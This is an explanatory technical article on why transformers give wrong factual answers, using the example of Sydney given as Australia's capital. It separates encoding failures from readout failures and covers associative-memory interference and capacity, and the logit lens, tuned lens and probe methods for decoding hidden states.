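# Where factual retrieval errors arise in transformers: encoding the right value or reading it out

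## What it means for a fact to be stored, encoded and read out

A factual retrieval error is a wrong answer that a language model gives to a question about the world, such as "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers), pass these vectors through a stack of layers, and end with a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Without a search tool, a transformer can only state facts about Australia using its weights, the numbers fixed by training. It takes many steps to compute an answer from the weights, and you can't tell from the wrong answer alone which step failed.

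A wrong answer is usually explained in one of two ways. Either the model never computed "Canberra" while processing the question, which would be an encoding failure, or it computed "Canberra" but output something else, which would be a readout failure. The two are hard to separate cleanly because "encoding" has at least three meanings in the literature, and the verdict can depend on which part of the network one examines. Three claims are also easily confused: that the weights hold the fact, that its value is present in the model's internal states on the run that failed, and that the last step of the computation ranks it first. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

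Naming Sydney as Australia's capital is a teaching example here rather than a common error, since even very small models tend to answer correctly. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, correctly answers Canberra. A further-trained version also names Canberra, but then wrongly calls it the largest city in Australia, which is Sydney. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a reasoning trace closer to the error, in which a 7-billion-parameter model writes "Sydney, which is the capital". But Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, and it is unclear from the trace which capital the model means.

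### From the question to a token

A fact of this kind has a subject (Australia), a relation ("capital of") and a value (Canberra). The subject and relation together are the key the model has to use to find the value.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia? Answer:". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an embedding table supplies a starting vector for each token. The vectors then go through the layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied two models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, one with 48 layers and one with 28. Leaving out normalization, they describe what a layer does to the vector at one token position as a sum:

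h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the vector for that position after layer ℓ. The layer's attention contributes a(ℓ), and its feed-forward network (also called the MLP) contributes m(ℓ). Each layer only adds to what it receives, so the hidden state is a running total, which many papers call the residual stream.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each of its several heads assigns weights to the positions and adds a weighted mixture of their transformed vectors to the state at the current position. In a decoder-only transformer, the type behind most chatbots, attention can use information from the current position and earlier ones, but not later ones. Word order therefore affects what the state at each position can contain. In "What is the capital of Australia?" the state at "Australia" can already contain information about the relation,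 because "capital" comes first. This isn't possible in a prompt that begins "Australia has its capital in", where "capital" comes after "Australia".

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. Many researchers treat these layers as memories in which a pattern in the incoming state acts as the key and the vector the layer adds to the state acts as the value.

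The readout comes last and uses only the state at the answer position, which is the last token of the prompt, here the colon. The model normalizes this final state and takes its dot product with each vector in the unembedding matrix, which has one vector per vocabulary token. Each dot product is a token's score, or logit, and greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, define the margin as the score of the right token minus the score of its strongest competitor. If "Canberra" scores 14.2 and "Sydney" 15.0 (invented figures), the margin is −0.8 and the model outputs "Sydney". Many tokenizers split a name like Canberra into pieces, in which case the same reasoning applies to the first piece.

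Geva and colleagues blocked individual connections in models that were answering correctly and inferred how an answer such as "Canberra" reaches the answer position. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the state at the subject's last token. For Australia, these might include Sydney, Canberra, kangaroos and dollars. Information about the relation travels to the answer position. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute from the subject's state, a pattern that appeared in about 70% of the predictions. The study deliberately excluded wrong answers, so it does not show where in this process errors arise.

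### Where "Canberra" can get lost

Retrieval can fail at each stage of that route. In a lookup failure, the right value never appears in the hidden states. The state at "Australia" encodes Sydney, kangaroos and dollars, but not Canberra, and no later layer supplies it. In a selection failure, the state at "Australia" does encode Canberra, but attention carries "Sydney" to the colon. In an output failure, "Canberra" reaches the colon, and one can decode it from the state there, but the readout gives "Sydney" a higher score.

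The model prints "Sydney" in all of these cases. They differ in what an observer would find inside, and in the answer to the two-way question:

| Failure | "Canberra" decodable at "Australia"? | "Canberra" decodable at the answer position? | Verdict when asked about the subject's state | Verdict when asked about the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | No | No | Encoding failure | Encoding failure |
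| Selection | Yes | No | Readout failure | Encoding failure |
| Output | Yes | Yes | Readout failure | Readout failure |

The error in the selection row can correctly be described as a failure of either readout or encoding, depending on which token is inspected. Someone who inspects the state at "Australia" finds the right value and concludes that the model failed to read it out, while someone who inspects the state at the colon finds no "Canberra" and concludes that the model failed to encode it.

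Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, sorted errors by what happens at the subject's last token. They applied the model's own readout to the feed-forward outputs there, a technique called the logit lens, and checked how high the right answer ranked. If it stayed outside the top 1% of the vocabulary in every layer, they called the error a failure of knowledge enrichment, which corresponds to a lookup failure. They called all other errors failures of answer extraction. Extraction accounted for 77.9% of errors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. In these errors, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, much as Australia is more strongly associated with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

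By this criterion, most of Llama-2's errors were readout failures at the subject's state. But the criterion is generous. The top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, so a "Canberra" in 300th place would count as retrieved. The extraction class also includes everything that can go wrong after the subject, both selection failures and output failures. An unknown part of the 77.9% would count as encoding failures if one looked at the answer position instead.

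The layer matters as well as the position. A decoder might be able to recover "Canberra" from the colon's state two thirds of the way up the network but not at the top. Ruscio and Thompson look at the last token of the prompt, search the layers between 40% and 90% of the network's depth, and report results separately for each of three decoders. In their paper, "read" means that a decoder can recover the right token from these middle layers, and "write" means that the final readout ranks it first. They describe what others call a readout failure as an answer that is readable but not written.

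### What "encoding" refers to

In one common usage, a model's weights encode a fact, whether or not the model is running. *From Storage to Access* (2026) uses the word this way when it argues that a model's greedy answer gives only a lower bound on what the model encodes. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) also uses it this way, and tests whether a fact is encoded by looking only at the model's behaviour.

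In work on model internals, "encode" more often describes a hidden state during a single pass through the network. The state encodes something if a decoder can recover it from the vector at some position and layer. Geva and colleagues use the word both ways in one paper, saying that models encode factual knowledge in their parameters and that the subject's state comes to encode many attributes.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses "encoder" and "decoder" in a narrower technical sense, for the two halves of a feed-forward layer built by hand. The encoder maps the key to a short code for the value, and the decoder expands that code into a full-length vector that points to the right value. For example, the encoder would turn the vector for "capital of Australia" into a compressed code for Canberra. Both halves are part of the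 lookup within a single layer, so a fault in this decoder is not a fault in the model's final readout.

The claim that a model "encodes the answer but fails to produce it" can be true of the weights even if it is false of every hidden state on the failed pass. Using "stored" for weights and "encoded" for hidden states helps avoid this ambiguity, and claims about encoding are clearer when they name the decoder, position and layer.

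### Stored facts that the query does not reach

Many papers use the term "recall failure" when a model holds a fact but does not produce it. Such a failure does not imply that the answer was available inside the model and lost at the output stage. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) points out that tying a fact to particular parameters does not explain how a query gets access to it on an ordinary forward pass.

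Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, produced the gap between storage and access in a small experiment. They use the same strict definition as Dugan and colleagues, under which a layer stores a set of facts if, for every clean key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value's vector than with any other value's vector, so that every margin is positive. Garcia and colleagues trained an attention-only transformer block, froze it, and inserted a separately trained fact-storing layer, also frozen. The block then received a key hidden among junk tokens and had to output the matching value.

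By the definition, the layer stored all the facts as soon as its smallest margin rose above zero. But the block as a whole kept making errors at lookup until that margin was well above zero. Attention delivers the key with some of the junk mixed in, and a layer with small margins can return the wrong value for that mixture.

This synthetic task with a tiny model shows that the situation is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. Full-size models show signs of something similar. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact under different tasks, which suggests that a fact stored for one form of question may not be usable for another. *Before the Word* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Biran and colleagues on questions that require two facts in a row. Copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected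 up to 66% of the previously wrong cases. The copying adds no knowledge to the weights, so it seems that the ordinary pass had often failed to retrieve a fact that the weights held.

Behavioural tests cannot detect this difference. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (a different paper from Ruscio and Thompson's, despite the title), gave models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers of two or more tokens. They caution that such a correction does not show that the model had encoded the fact, since the cue carries information about the answer. The added token is also processed through all the layers at its own position, so the model can carry out a new lookup with a more specific key. A model that completes "Can" to "Canberra" may have had "Canberra" available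 before the cue, or may have found it only after it.

Some apparent recall failures are not retrieval failures. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) but whose answers an exact-match test marked wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of these cases, the problem was the answer's format or length. A prompt with four worked examples recovered correct answers to 90% of the 300 questions.

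### Why the location matters

If the weights do not hold a fact, the remedy is more training data that contains it, or a larger model with room for it. If they do hold it, Calderon and colleagues recommend looking to later training, or letting the model reason in writing before it answers. But a model can fail to produce a stored fact for different reasons, and the remedies differ too. Training on many phrasings of the same fact might fix a lookup failure caused by a poor query, as might written reasoning that puts helpful words into the context. In a selection failure, the model picks "Sydney" over Australia's other attributes, and neither more data about Australia nor a better output stage would help much. A method that adjusts the final scores, or takes the answer from an earlier state, would probably address the fault only in an output failure.

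A successful repair also doesn't show where the fault was. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final hidden state so that it pointed towards the right answer as strongly as it typically does when the model succeeds. In the eight models of their main study, this made the right first token the top prediction in 83% to 92% of failures, whether or not a decoder had found the answer in the middle layers. A strong enough edit towards the right answer at the last step can compensate for a fault at any earlier step, and Ruscio and Thompson say that their edit does not identify the upstream cause.

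What one can infer from a model's internals also depends on where the error arises. If most wrong answers were output failures, a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) could recover right answers that the model never prints. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where the model chose the wrong candidate, a probe on the final layer picked the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance rate. However, the task appears to have used values given in the prompt, so the result does not carry over directly to facts learned in training. After a lookup failure, the same probe would find nothing, and that would not show whether the weights hold the fact.

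A positive result at the subject's position also calls for caution. If a decoder recovers both "Canberra" and "Sydney" from the state at "Australia", this shows that the model associates both cities with the country, but not that the state contains information about which one is the capital.

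## How weights store key-value pairs, and why a lookup returns the wrong value

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the view of these layers as memories its main empirical support. Leaving out bias terms, they write the layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

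Here x is the incoming hidden state and f is the nonlinear function, often one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of the matrix K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The output is a sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key matches x.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces the comparison with a memory to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues later inspected the memories in a trained model, which had 16 layers with 4,096 key-value pairs in each. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, but many of the patterns weren't facts. One key responded to text ending in the word "press", and another to text about television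 shows.

The values matched their keys only loosely. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of values ranked highest the token that came next in the passage that most strongly activated their key, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower ten layers, the rate was close to zero. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value in it.

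Facts can share the same weights, so the layer doesn't keep "Canberra" in a slot of its own labelled "capital of Australia". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer, which seems the right level of confidence. An explanation of failed lookups has to allow for this sharing, and the simplest model in which facts share weights is a single matrix.

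### Several facts in one matrix

A linear associative memory, a model that dates from the early 1970s, gives each fact j a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. "Key" now means the vector for a whole subject and relation, such as "capital of Australia", rather than a row of K. The memory is a sum with one term per fact:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a matrix that turns any query x into (kⱼ · x)vⱼ. In other words, it measures how well the query matches the key and returns that much of the value. If all keys have length 1, querying the memory with k₁ gives

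Wk₁ = v₁ + (k₂ · k₁)v₂ + (k₃ · k₁)v₃ + … + (kₙ · k₁)vₙ

The first term is the right value and everything after it is interference. The interference disappears if k₁ is perpendicular to all the other keys. But a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a memory with more than d facts must have some keys that overlap.

Trained weights have a form related to W. For each training example, gradient descent adds the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input to a linear layer's weights. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* expresses any linear layer trained this way as a function of its training data. W is an idealization because it uses clean values in place of the error signals. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a single step of gradient descent on a suitable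 loss produces exactly the sum that defines W.

Three facts in two dimensions are enough to produce an error. Let A = (1, 0) stand for Canberra and B = (0, 1) for Sydney. The key vectors below are invented, and all have length 1. The decoder picks the value with the larger dot product, which here is the larger coordinate.

| Query | Key | Right value | Vector returned | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
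| Capital of Australia | (1, 0) | A (Canberra) | (1, 1.4) | B (Sydney) |
| Largest city in Australia | (0.6, 0.8) | B (Sydney) | (0.6, 1) | B (Sydney) |
| Capital of New South Wales | (0.8, −0.6) | B (Sydney) | (0.8, 1) | B (Sydney) |

The key for "capital of Australia" has a dot product of 0.6 with the key for "largest city" and 0.8 with the key for "capital of New South Wales". Querying it therefore returns A + 0.6B + 0.8B, or (1, 1.4), where A is the value for Canberra and B is the value for Sydney. Canberra's coefficient of 1 is larger than either 0.6 or 0.8, but the other two facts share the value Sydney, so their contributions add up to 1.4 and the lookup returns Sydney.

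A better matrix wouldn't fix this error, because the "capital of Australia" key equals 0.6 times the "largest city" key plus 0.8 times the "New South Wales" key. Any linear layer must therefore return the same mixture of those two keys' outputs. If both outputs score Sydney above Canberra, the mixture does too.

A nonlinear layer can avoid this error by suppressing partial matches. If it squares each dot product before weighting the values, the interference falls to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which only ties with the correct value. Cubing reduces the interference to 0.216 + 0.512 = 0.728, so the layer returns (1, 0.728), which decodes correctly as Canberra. The other two queries remain correct. Nichani and colleagues use the same idea in their construction for feed-forward layers, where high powers of the dot product let the layer store many more facts.

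### The same vector under two decoders

A different decoding rule gets all three facts right from the original, linear memory. The rule is to answer A if the second coordinate exceeds 1.2 and B otherwise, and the returned second coordinates are 1.4, 1 and 1. The vector (1, 1.4) would be classed as corrupted under the dot-product decoder, but the threshold rule recovers the right answer from it. The choice of decoder can therefore change whether an error is classified as an encoding failure or a readout failure, even at a single position and layer.

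But someone could have chosen the threshold of 1.2 by looking at the three answers, so the rule may fit those three points without capturing anything about how the layer represents values. We can test this by changing the facts. If "capital of Australia" has the value B and the other two keys have A, the memory returns (1.4, 1), (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.8). The threshold rule answers B every time and gets two of the three wrong. The dot-product decoder makes one error, on the same key as before.

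Dugan and colleagues used a test of this kind on a small transformer they had trained around a frozen fact-storing layer. They replaced the layer with one that held different facts and measured accuracy only after the swap. To pass, the transformer had to have learned to use the layer rather than memorizing the original facts in its attention weights.

Still, a model could implement a rule like the threshold with a unit in a later feed-forward layer that activates when the second coordinate exceeds 1.2 and adds a large amount of A. The model would then recover from the interference and print "Canberra". So whether the value has been lost in one layer depends on what later layers do with that layer's output, even if the layer's own weights are fixed.

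The algebra makes the dependence on the decoder explicit. Garcia and colleagues split the margin of the right value over a competitor into a signal, which comes from the fact itself, and cross-talk, which comes from all the others. This is the margin introduced earlier for the final output, here applied to a single layer. For the memory W, with the right value v₁ and a competitor c, it is

margin = (v₁ − c) · v₁ + Σ (kⱼ · k₁)(v₁ − c) · vⱼ

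where the sum runs over the other facts. For "capital of Australia", the signal is 1 and the cross-talk is −1.4, leaving a margin of −0.4. An error occurs when the interference in a competitor's favour exceeds the margin that the right value would have without it. Interference that raises both scores equally does no harm.

The decoder's value vectors appear in both terms of the margin, so without a decoder, neither the margin nor the success of the lookup is defined. The vector (1, 1.4) alone therefore doesn't determine where the error arose. We can attribute the error to storage if we hold the dot-product decoder fixed, or to decoding if we hold the weights fixed and allow the threshold rule.

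Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, any feed-forward layer, even a nonlinear one, is equivalent to an associative memory over a set of stored examples, with a more general measure of similarity in place of the dot product. The "values" in this memory are the layer's own outputs for those examples, whether or not those outputs are correct. The theorem therefore lets us describe ordinary layers in terms of interference, but it doesn't show that training stored clean facts in them.

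### How many facts fit

Full-size models show some evidence of interference. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) computed, for each layer, a matrix whose off-diagonal entries would all be zero if the stored facts did not overlap. Every layer of every language model examined had some nonzero off-diagonal entries, although the entries were closer to zero in larger models. Because of this overlap, editing one fact in the weights can change another. Changing the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky's native language to French also made the model give French as Vladimir Bukovsky's native language.

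Nichani and colleagues calculated how many facts a memory can hold before interference causes errors. They assumed random key and value vectors of length 1, and a different value for every key. In their first theorem, they proved that under these assumptions the plain sum W retrieves all N facts with high probability, as long as its d² weights outnumber the facts by a factor that grows as a power of log N.

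The proof concerns the margin by which the right value outscores one wrong value. Across random draws of the vectors, this margin has an average of 1 and a variance of roughly 2/d + 2N/d². When d = 1,000, there are a million weights. With 10,000 facts, the standard deviation is about 0.15, so a margin of zero is nearly seven standard deviations below the average and errors should be very rare. With 100,000 facts, the standard deviation is about 0.45. If the margins follow a bell curve, any given wrong value then beats the right one about 1.3% of the time. Since there are 99,999 wrong values, about 1,300 of them would outscore the right one on an average query.

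The Canberra example violates the assumption that every key has its own value. In the variance calculation, an unrelated fact contributes 2/d², but a fact whose value is the competing answer contributes about 1/d. At d = 1,000, one extra fact with the answer "Sydney" adds as much variance to the comparison between Canberra and Sydney as 500 unrelated facts. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a linear memory can fall from around d² to as little as d when keys share values. Real facts often share values, so one might expect many failed lookups to return common answers, but a result about random vectors can't establish this for trained models.

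Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, asked what the best possible matrix can do, again with random vectors and a different value for each key. For p facts, they found a sharp limit at

p log p / d² = 1/2

They derived and proved it for a simplified problem in which each key has its own set of competing values. Barnfield and colleagues have since proved the same limit for the original problem. With a million weights, the formula gives about 46,500 facts, or one for every 21 or 22 weights. The formula is exact only as d grows without bound, and at the sizes tested, trained matrices stored somewhat more than it predicts.

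The plain sum gives the right values widely varying scores, so some facts are retrieved by a wide margin while others are retrieved wrongly. The best matrix instead raises the right values' scores to just above the highest score expected among the wrong values. This uses the weights efficiently, but it would leave many facts with only a narrow margin.

For a feed-forward layer with m hidden units, Nichani and colleagues proved that capacity grows with the number of weights, m × d, again up to powers of a logarithm. They then trained both kinds of memory and found that the largest set of facts each could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew in line with the theory. They also showed that no method can do much better, because storing N facts with M equally likely values takes about N log M bits. In one-layer transformers, they found that attention weights can store facts in place of feed-forward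 weights, so a fact may be stored even if the feed-forward layers don't hold it.

### When the values are hard to decode

Dugan and colleagues calculate that Nichani's feed-forward construction needs a number of parameters proportional to |K| log¹²|V| for its guarantee to hold, where |K| is the number of keys and |V| the number of values. The theoretical minimum is proportional to |K| log|V|. For 50,000 values, the eleven extra powers of the logarithm multiply the requirement by more than 100 billion. The gap in practice was far smaller, and we can infer little about realistic layers from the guarantee alone.

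The encoder-decoder layer that Dugan and colleagues built closes most of this gap by keeping its internal codes short. The encoder needs roughly two parameters per fact for each number in the code, so a code as long as the value vector would require a number of parameters proportional to d|K|. A much shorter code is enough because the decoder's output only has to score highest with the right value, even if it doesn't reproduce the value vector exactly. A random projection to a short code usually preserves which value scores highest.

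The length of code depends on how easily a decoder can tell the values apart, which Dugan and colleagues measure with a quantity called decodability:

ρ(V) = max over all uᵢ of min over i ≠ j of [(vᵢ − vⱼ) · uᵢ] / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖)

Each value vᵢ has an output uᵢ that favours it by the largest margin over its closest competitor. Dividing by the vectors' lengths removes their effect on the margin, and ρ is the margin for the value that is hardest to select. The layer size needed to store the facts is proportional to |K| log|V| / ρ², so halving ρ makes the layer about four times as large. This size matches the theoretical minimum when ρ stays above some fixed positive number.

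The best output for retrieving a value often differs from the stored value vector. Dugan and colleagues give the example of two values that point in the same direction, v₁ = e and v₂ = 2e, where e has length 1. If a layer returns exactly v₁, then v₁ scores 1 and v₂ scores 2, so the decoder wrongly picks v₂. If the layer returns −e, the scores are −1 and −2, and the decoder correctly picks v₁. Similarity between the output and the stored vector therefore doesn't reliably show whether a lookup will succeed.

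With a third value, 3e, training cannot make a layer retrieve 2e under this decoder. The value 3e scores highest when the output has a positive component along e, e scores highest when that component is negative, and all three values tie when it is zero. Retrieving 2e would require moving the value vectors or changing the decoding rule.

In experiments with synthetic facts, ρ predicted how large a layer had to be with an R² above 97% (100% is a perfect fit), both for constructed layers and for layers trained by gradient descent. The largest similarity between any two values was a much worse predictor, with an R² of about 44% for constructed layers and 10% for trained ones. The constructed layers needed between 5 and 150 times fewer parameters than Nichani's, and the trained layers needed about 20 times fewer than the constructed ones. So the encoder-decoder design reproduces how the number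 of parameters grows with the number of facts, but it probably doesn't fully explain what gradient descent finds.

### Queries that don't match the stored key

All of these capacity results assume that the query exactly matches the stored key, but Garcia and colleagues used noisy queries in their experiment.

In the three-fact memory, "largest city in Australia" has a margin of 0.4 with clean keys, and "capital of New South Wales" has a margin of 0.2. When the same disturbance, (−0.5, −0.25), is added to both queries, the "largest city" query returns (0.1, 0.25), which still decodes as Sydney. The "New South Wales" query returns (0.3, 0.25), which decodes as Canberra. The memory passes the clean-key test for both facts, but with this disturbance it retrieves only one correctly.

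Garcia and colleagues derived how the smallest margin in a layer shrinks as the layer fills up. For F facts with randomly oriented keys and values, their simplest construction guarantees

smallest margin ≥ 1 − C √(F log F / (m × d))

where C is a constant. The measured margins followed this pattern closely, with an R² of at least 97%. Setting the margin to any fixed positive level gives a parameter count proportional to F log F, which matches the theoretical minimum. The match is in the number of parameters, and counting bits adds another logarithmic factor. When keys or values crowd together, the cost goes up, and it goes up further when the facts that a query partly activates are also the ones with the most confusable values. Canberra and Sydney would be a natural case of this.

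They also defined an attention noise ceiling, the largest distance between a stored key and any query that attention might deliver in its place. This ceiling rose with the number of irrelevant tokens in the prompt. They proved that a whole transformer block can retrieve all its facts with the same F log F scaling, as long as the ceiling stays below a limit. The limit is higher when the margin is larger, and lower when the layer amplifies small changes in its input more strongly.

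Packing in more facts can therefore make each of them harder to use. Dugan and colleagues observed this trade-off by applying whitening, which spreads out crowded vectors before the layer learns the facts. With more whitening, layers stored a larger share of the facts, but the surrounding transformer could correctly retrieve a smaller share of those stored. Layers that amplified their inputs more were also less usable. The thin margins that Giorlandino and colleagues found in the best linear memories also suggest this trade-off, although their study did not test noisy queries.

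It's unclear how far these results carry over to large language models. Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and fix parts of the attention mechanism to make their layers usable, so their block differed from a normal transformer block in ways that matter for retrieval.

When experimenters choose the keys a layer stores, they can feed it a clean key and see whether the error goes away. If it does, the fault lies in the query, or in a margin too small to tolerate the query's noise. Nobody has a list of the clean keys in a pretrained model, so a researcher who sees one answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia has to work from the hidden states that the question produced.

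## Testing whether the hidden states contain the answer

A hidden state is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a person can't tell by looking at it whether it contains an answer such as "Canberra". Researchers instead use a decoder, a function that turns the vector into a score for each possible answer. Decoders differ in how much training they need and in their training objective, so recovering the answer, or failing to, means different things for different decoders.

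### The logit lens

The logit lens sends the hidden state from a middle layer straight to the model's own readout:

scores(ℓ) = W_U · norm(h(ℓ))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalization. Some accounts, such as *LLM Microscope* (2025), leave the normalization out of the formula. Each layer only adds to a running total, so skipping the remaining layers is the same as setting their additions to zero, which is how *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) presents the method. The idea is that each layer revises a prediction of the next token, and the lens shows the prediction at a given layer.

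The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to intermediate hidden states. It needs no extra training, so a correct result can't come from a decoder that learned the answer elsewhere. If the lens ranks "Canberra" first at the colon two thirds of the way up the network, but the model then prints "Sydney", the right answer was available in a form the output layer could use, and the later layers overrode it.

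We learn much less from a miss, because middle layers don't have to represent answers in the output layer's coordinates. In an invented example that ignores normalization, Canberra's unembedding vector is (1, 0) and Sydney's is (0, 1), but the middle layers represent Canberra as (0, 1) and Sydney as (1, 0). A middle state of (0.2, 0.9) then represents Canberra, and later layers turn it into (0.9, 0.2), which correctly gives Canberra the higher output score. Applied to the middle state, the logit lens gives Canberra 0.2 and Sydney 0.9, even though the state encodes the right answer.

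Real models show problems of this sort. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens favours some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network, and that it works poorly on BLOOM and OPT 125M. Yu and colleagues relied on the logit lens to sort Llama-2's errors, so in some of the 22.1% of errors that they classed as failures of knowledge enrichment, the right answer may have been present in coordinates that the lens does not decode.

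The lens should also be checked at the top layer, where it should reproduce the model's output. In an earlier version of their study, Ruscio and Thompson normalized the final state twice, because common software returns it already normalized. The reconstructed top token matched the model's top token in only 16% to 88% of test prompts, depending on the model. After they corrected this, it matched in 96% to 100%.

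### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer:

scores(ℓ) = W_U · norm(A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

A(ℓ) is a matrix and b(ℓ) is a vector. Training adjusts both, while leaving the model unchanged, to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to those at the model's final layer. In the invented example, A(ℓ) would swap the two coordinates, and the lens would correctly return Canberra.

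The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, right or wrong. If the model is going to output "Sydney", an ideal tuned lens returns "Sydney" at every layer, including layers where a different decoder could have found "Canberra". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same objection more generally, arguing that the learned maps can hide intermediate steps and produce something that resembles the final output. It also cites evidence that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does.

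So if the lens ranks the right answer low, it may only have predicted the model's error correctly. A high ranking is more informative, since training never rewarded the lens for disagreeing with the model. But b is the same for every prompt, so the lens may rank a common answer high whatever the state contains. One can check this by asking about other countries and seeing whether "Canberra" drops in the ranking.

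### Training a probe for the value

A value probe learns from the right answers themselves. Researchers take questions with known answers, record the hidden state at one position and layer, and train a classifier on the pairs. The simplest version gives each candidate value v its own weight vector:

score(v) = w(v) · h(ℓ) + b(v)

Unlike the tuned lens, this probe is trained to predict "Canberra" even when the model outputs "Sydney", which makes it better suited to studying errors. But because its training data contain the correct answers, the probe can learn to give an answer that the hidden state doesn't contain.

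A probe can give the right answer even when the hidden state doesn't contain it, most directly by memorizing the answer in training. The state at "Australia" surely identifies Australia, and a probe trained on the pair Australia and Canberra can produce "Canberra" from that alone. Testing the probe on new phrasings doesn't rule this out, because the subject is the same. The test questions have to concern subjects absent from the probe's training data.

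Capitals make such a split awkward. Canberra is the capital of only one country, so a probe trained without Australia has no useful weight vector for it. Researchers can choose an attribute that many subjects share, such as city of birth. They can also score candidates through their embeddings, which lets the probe handle a value it never met in training:

score(v) = h(ℓ)ᵀ B e(v)

Here e(v) is the model's own embedding of the candidate and B is a single learned matrix. Ruscio and Thompson used a probe of this form, but they split their training and test data by record rather than by subject, a weakness they acknowledge.

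A probe can score well by guessing, even on unfamiliar subjects. If it has learned only that the question calls for a city, it will rank "Canberra" above nearly everything else in the vocabulary. A person's Italian-sounding name might raise the score of Milan as a birthplace without any stored fact about the person. The usual control is to compare the right answer's score with those of decoys, which are other answers to the same relation. Ruscio and Thompson counted an answer as readable only if it outscored up to eight decoys.

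For "capital of", the decoys might be Ottawa, Paris and Nairobi. Since these are all capitals, knowing that the answer is a capital isn't enough to pick out Canberra. But a hidden state that encodes general associations with Australia would still favour Canberra over Ottawa, even if it didn't encode which Australian city is the capital. Sydney is the most important competitor here, but it would never appear among these decoys because it isn't the capital of any country. A stricter test would add candidates associated with the same subject, such as Sydney and Melbourne.

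A large enough classifier can also find a pattern in almost any set of labels. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced controls that separate the representation's contribution from that of the probe's own capacity. One such control trains an identical probe on the same states with randomly assigned answers. Ruscio and Thompson's random-label probe flagged 10.0% to 14.9% of the models' failures as readable, not far from the 11.1% expected from guessing among nine candidates. The probe trained on the correct answers flagged 27.2% to 30.8%, but the logit lens, the tuned lens and this probe often identified different failures as readable.

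A probe that passes all these controls shows that the value can be predicted from the hidden state, but not that later layers use that information. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two linear probes trained on the same hidden states, one to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. Both worked, the second often with more than 90% accuracy, and their predictions diverged. A state can therefore carry a usable signal for the right option as well as a signal for the wrong option the model goes on to choose.

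### When a probe finds nothing

Linear probes can fail to find information that a network demonstrably has. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) trained a small recurrent network to remember 32 pairs of tokens from its input. This differs from a transformer recalling facts stored in its weights, but Larson could verify that the network's memory held the pairs. Given one token, the network picked its partner from the 32 candidates with 99.95% accuracy. When Larson erased the first of its two memory matrices, accuracy fell to 3.4% or less, which is about chance.

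Linear probes could not recover the partner's vector from the memory. In a separately trained copy of the network, the best probe's outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.17 to the correct vector, where 1 is a perfect match. A probe on the state just before the output layer reached 0.89.

Part of the explanation may be that the probes had to reproduce a whole vector, while the network had the easier task of scoring one token above 31 others. Dugan and colleagues' example of a layer that retrieves a value by returning its opposite shows how different these tasks can be. Later computation can also convert information that a linear probe cannot read into a form that the output layer can use.

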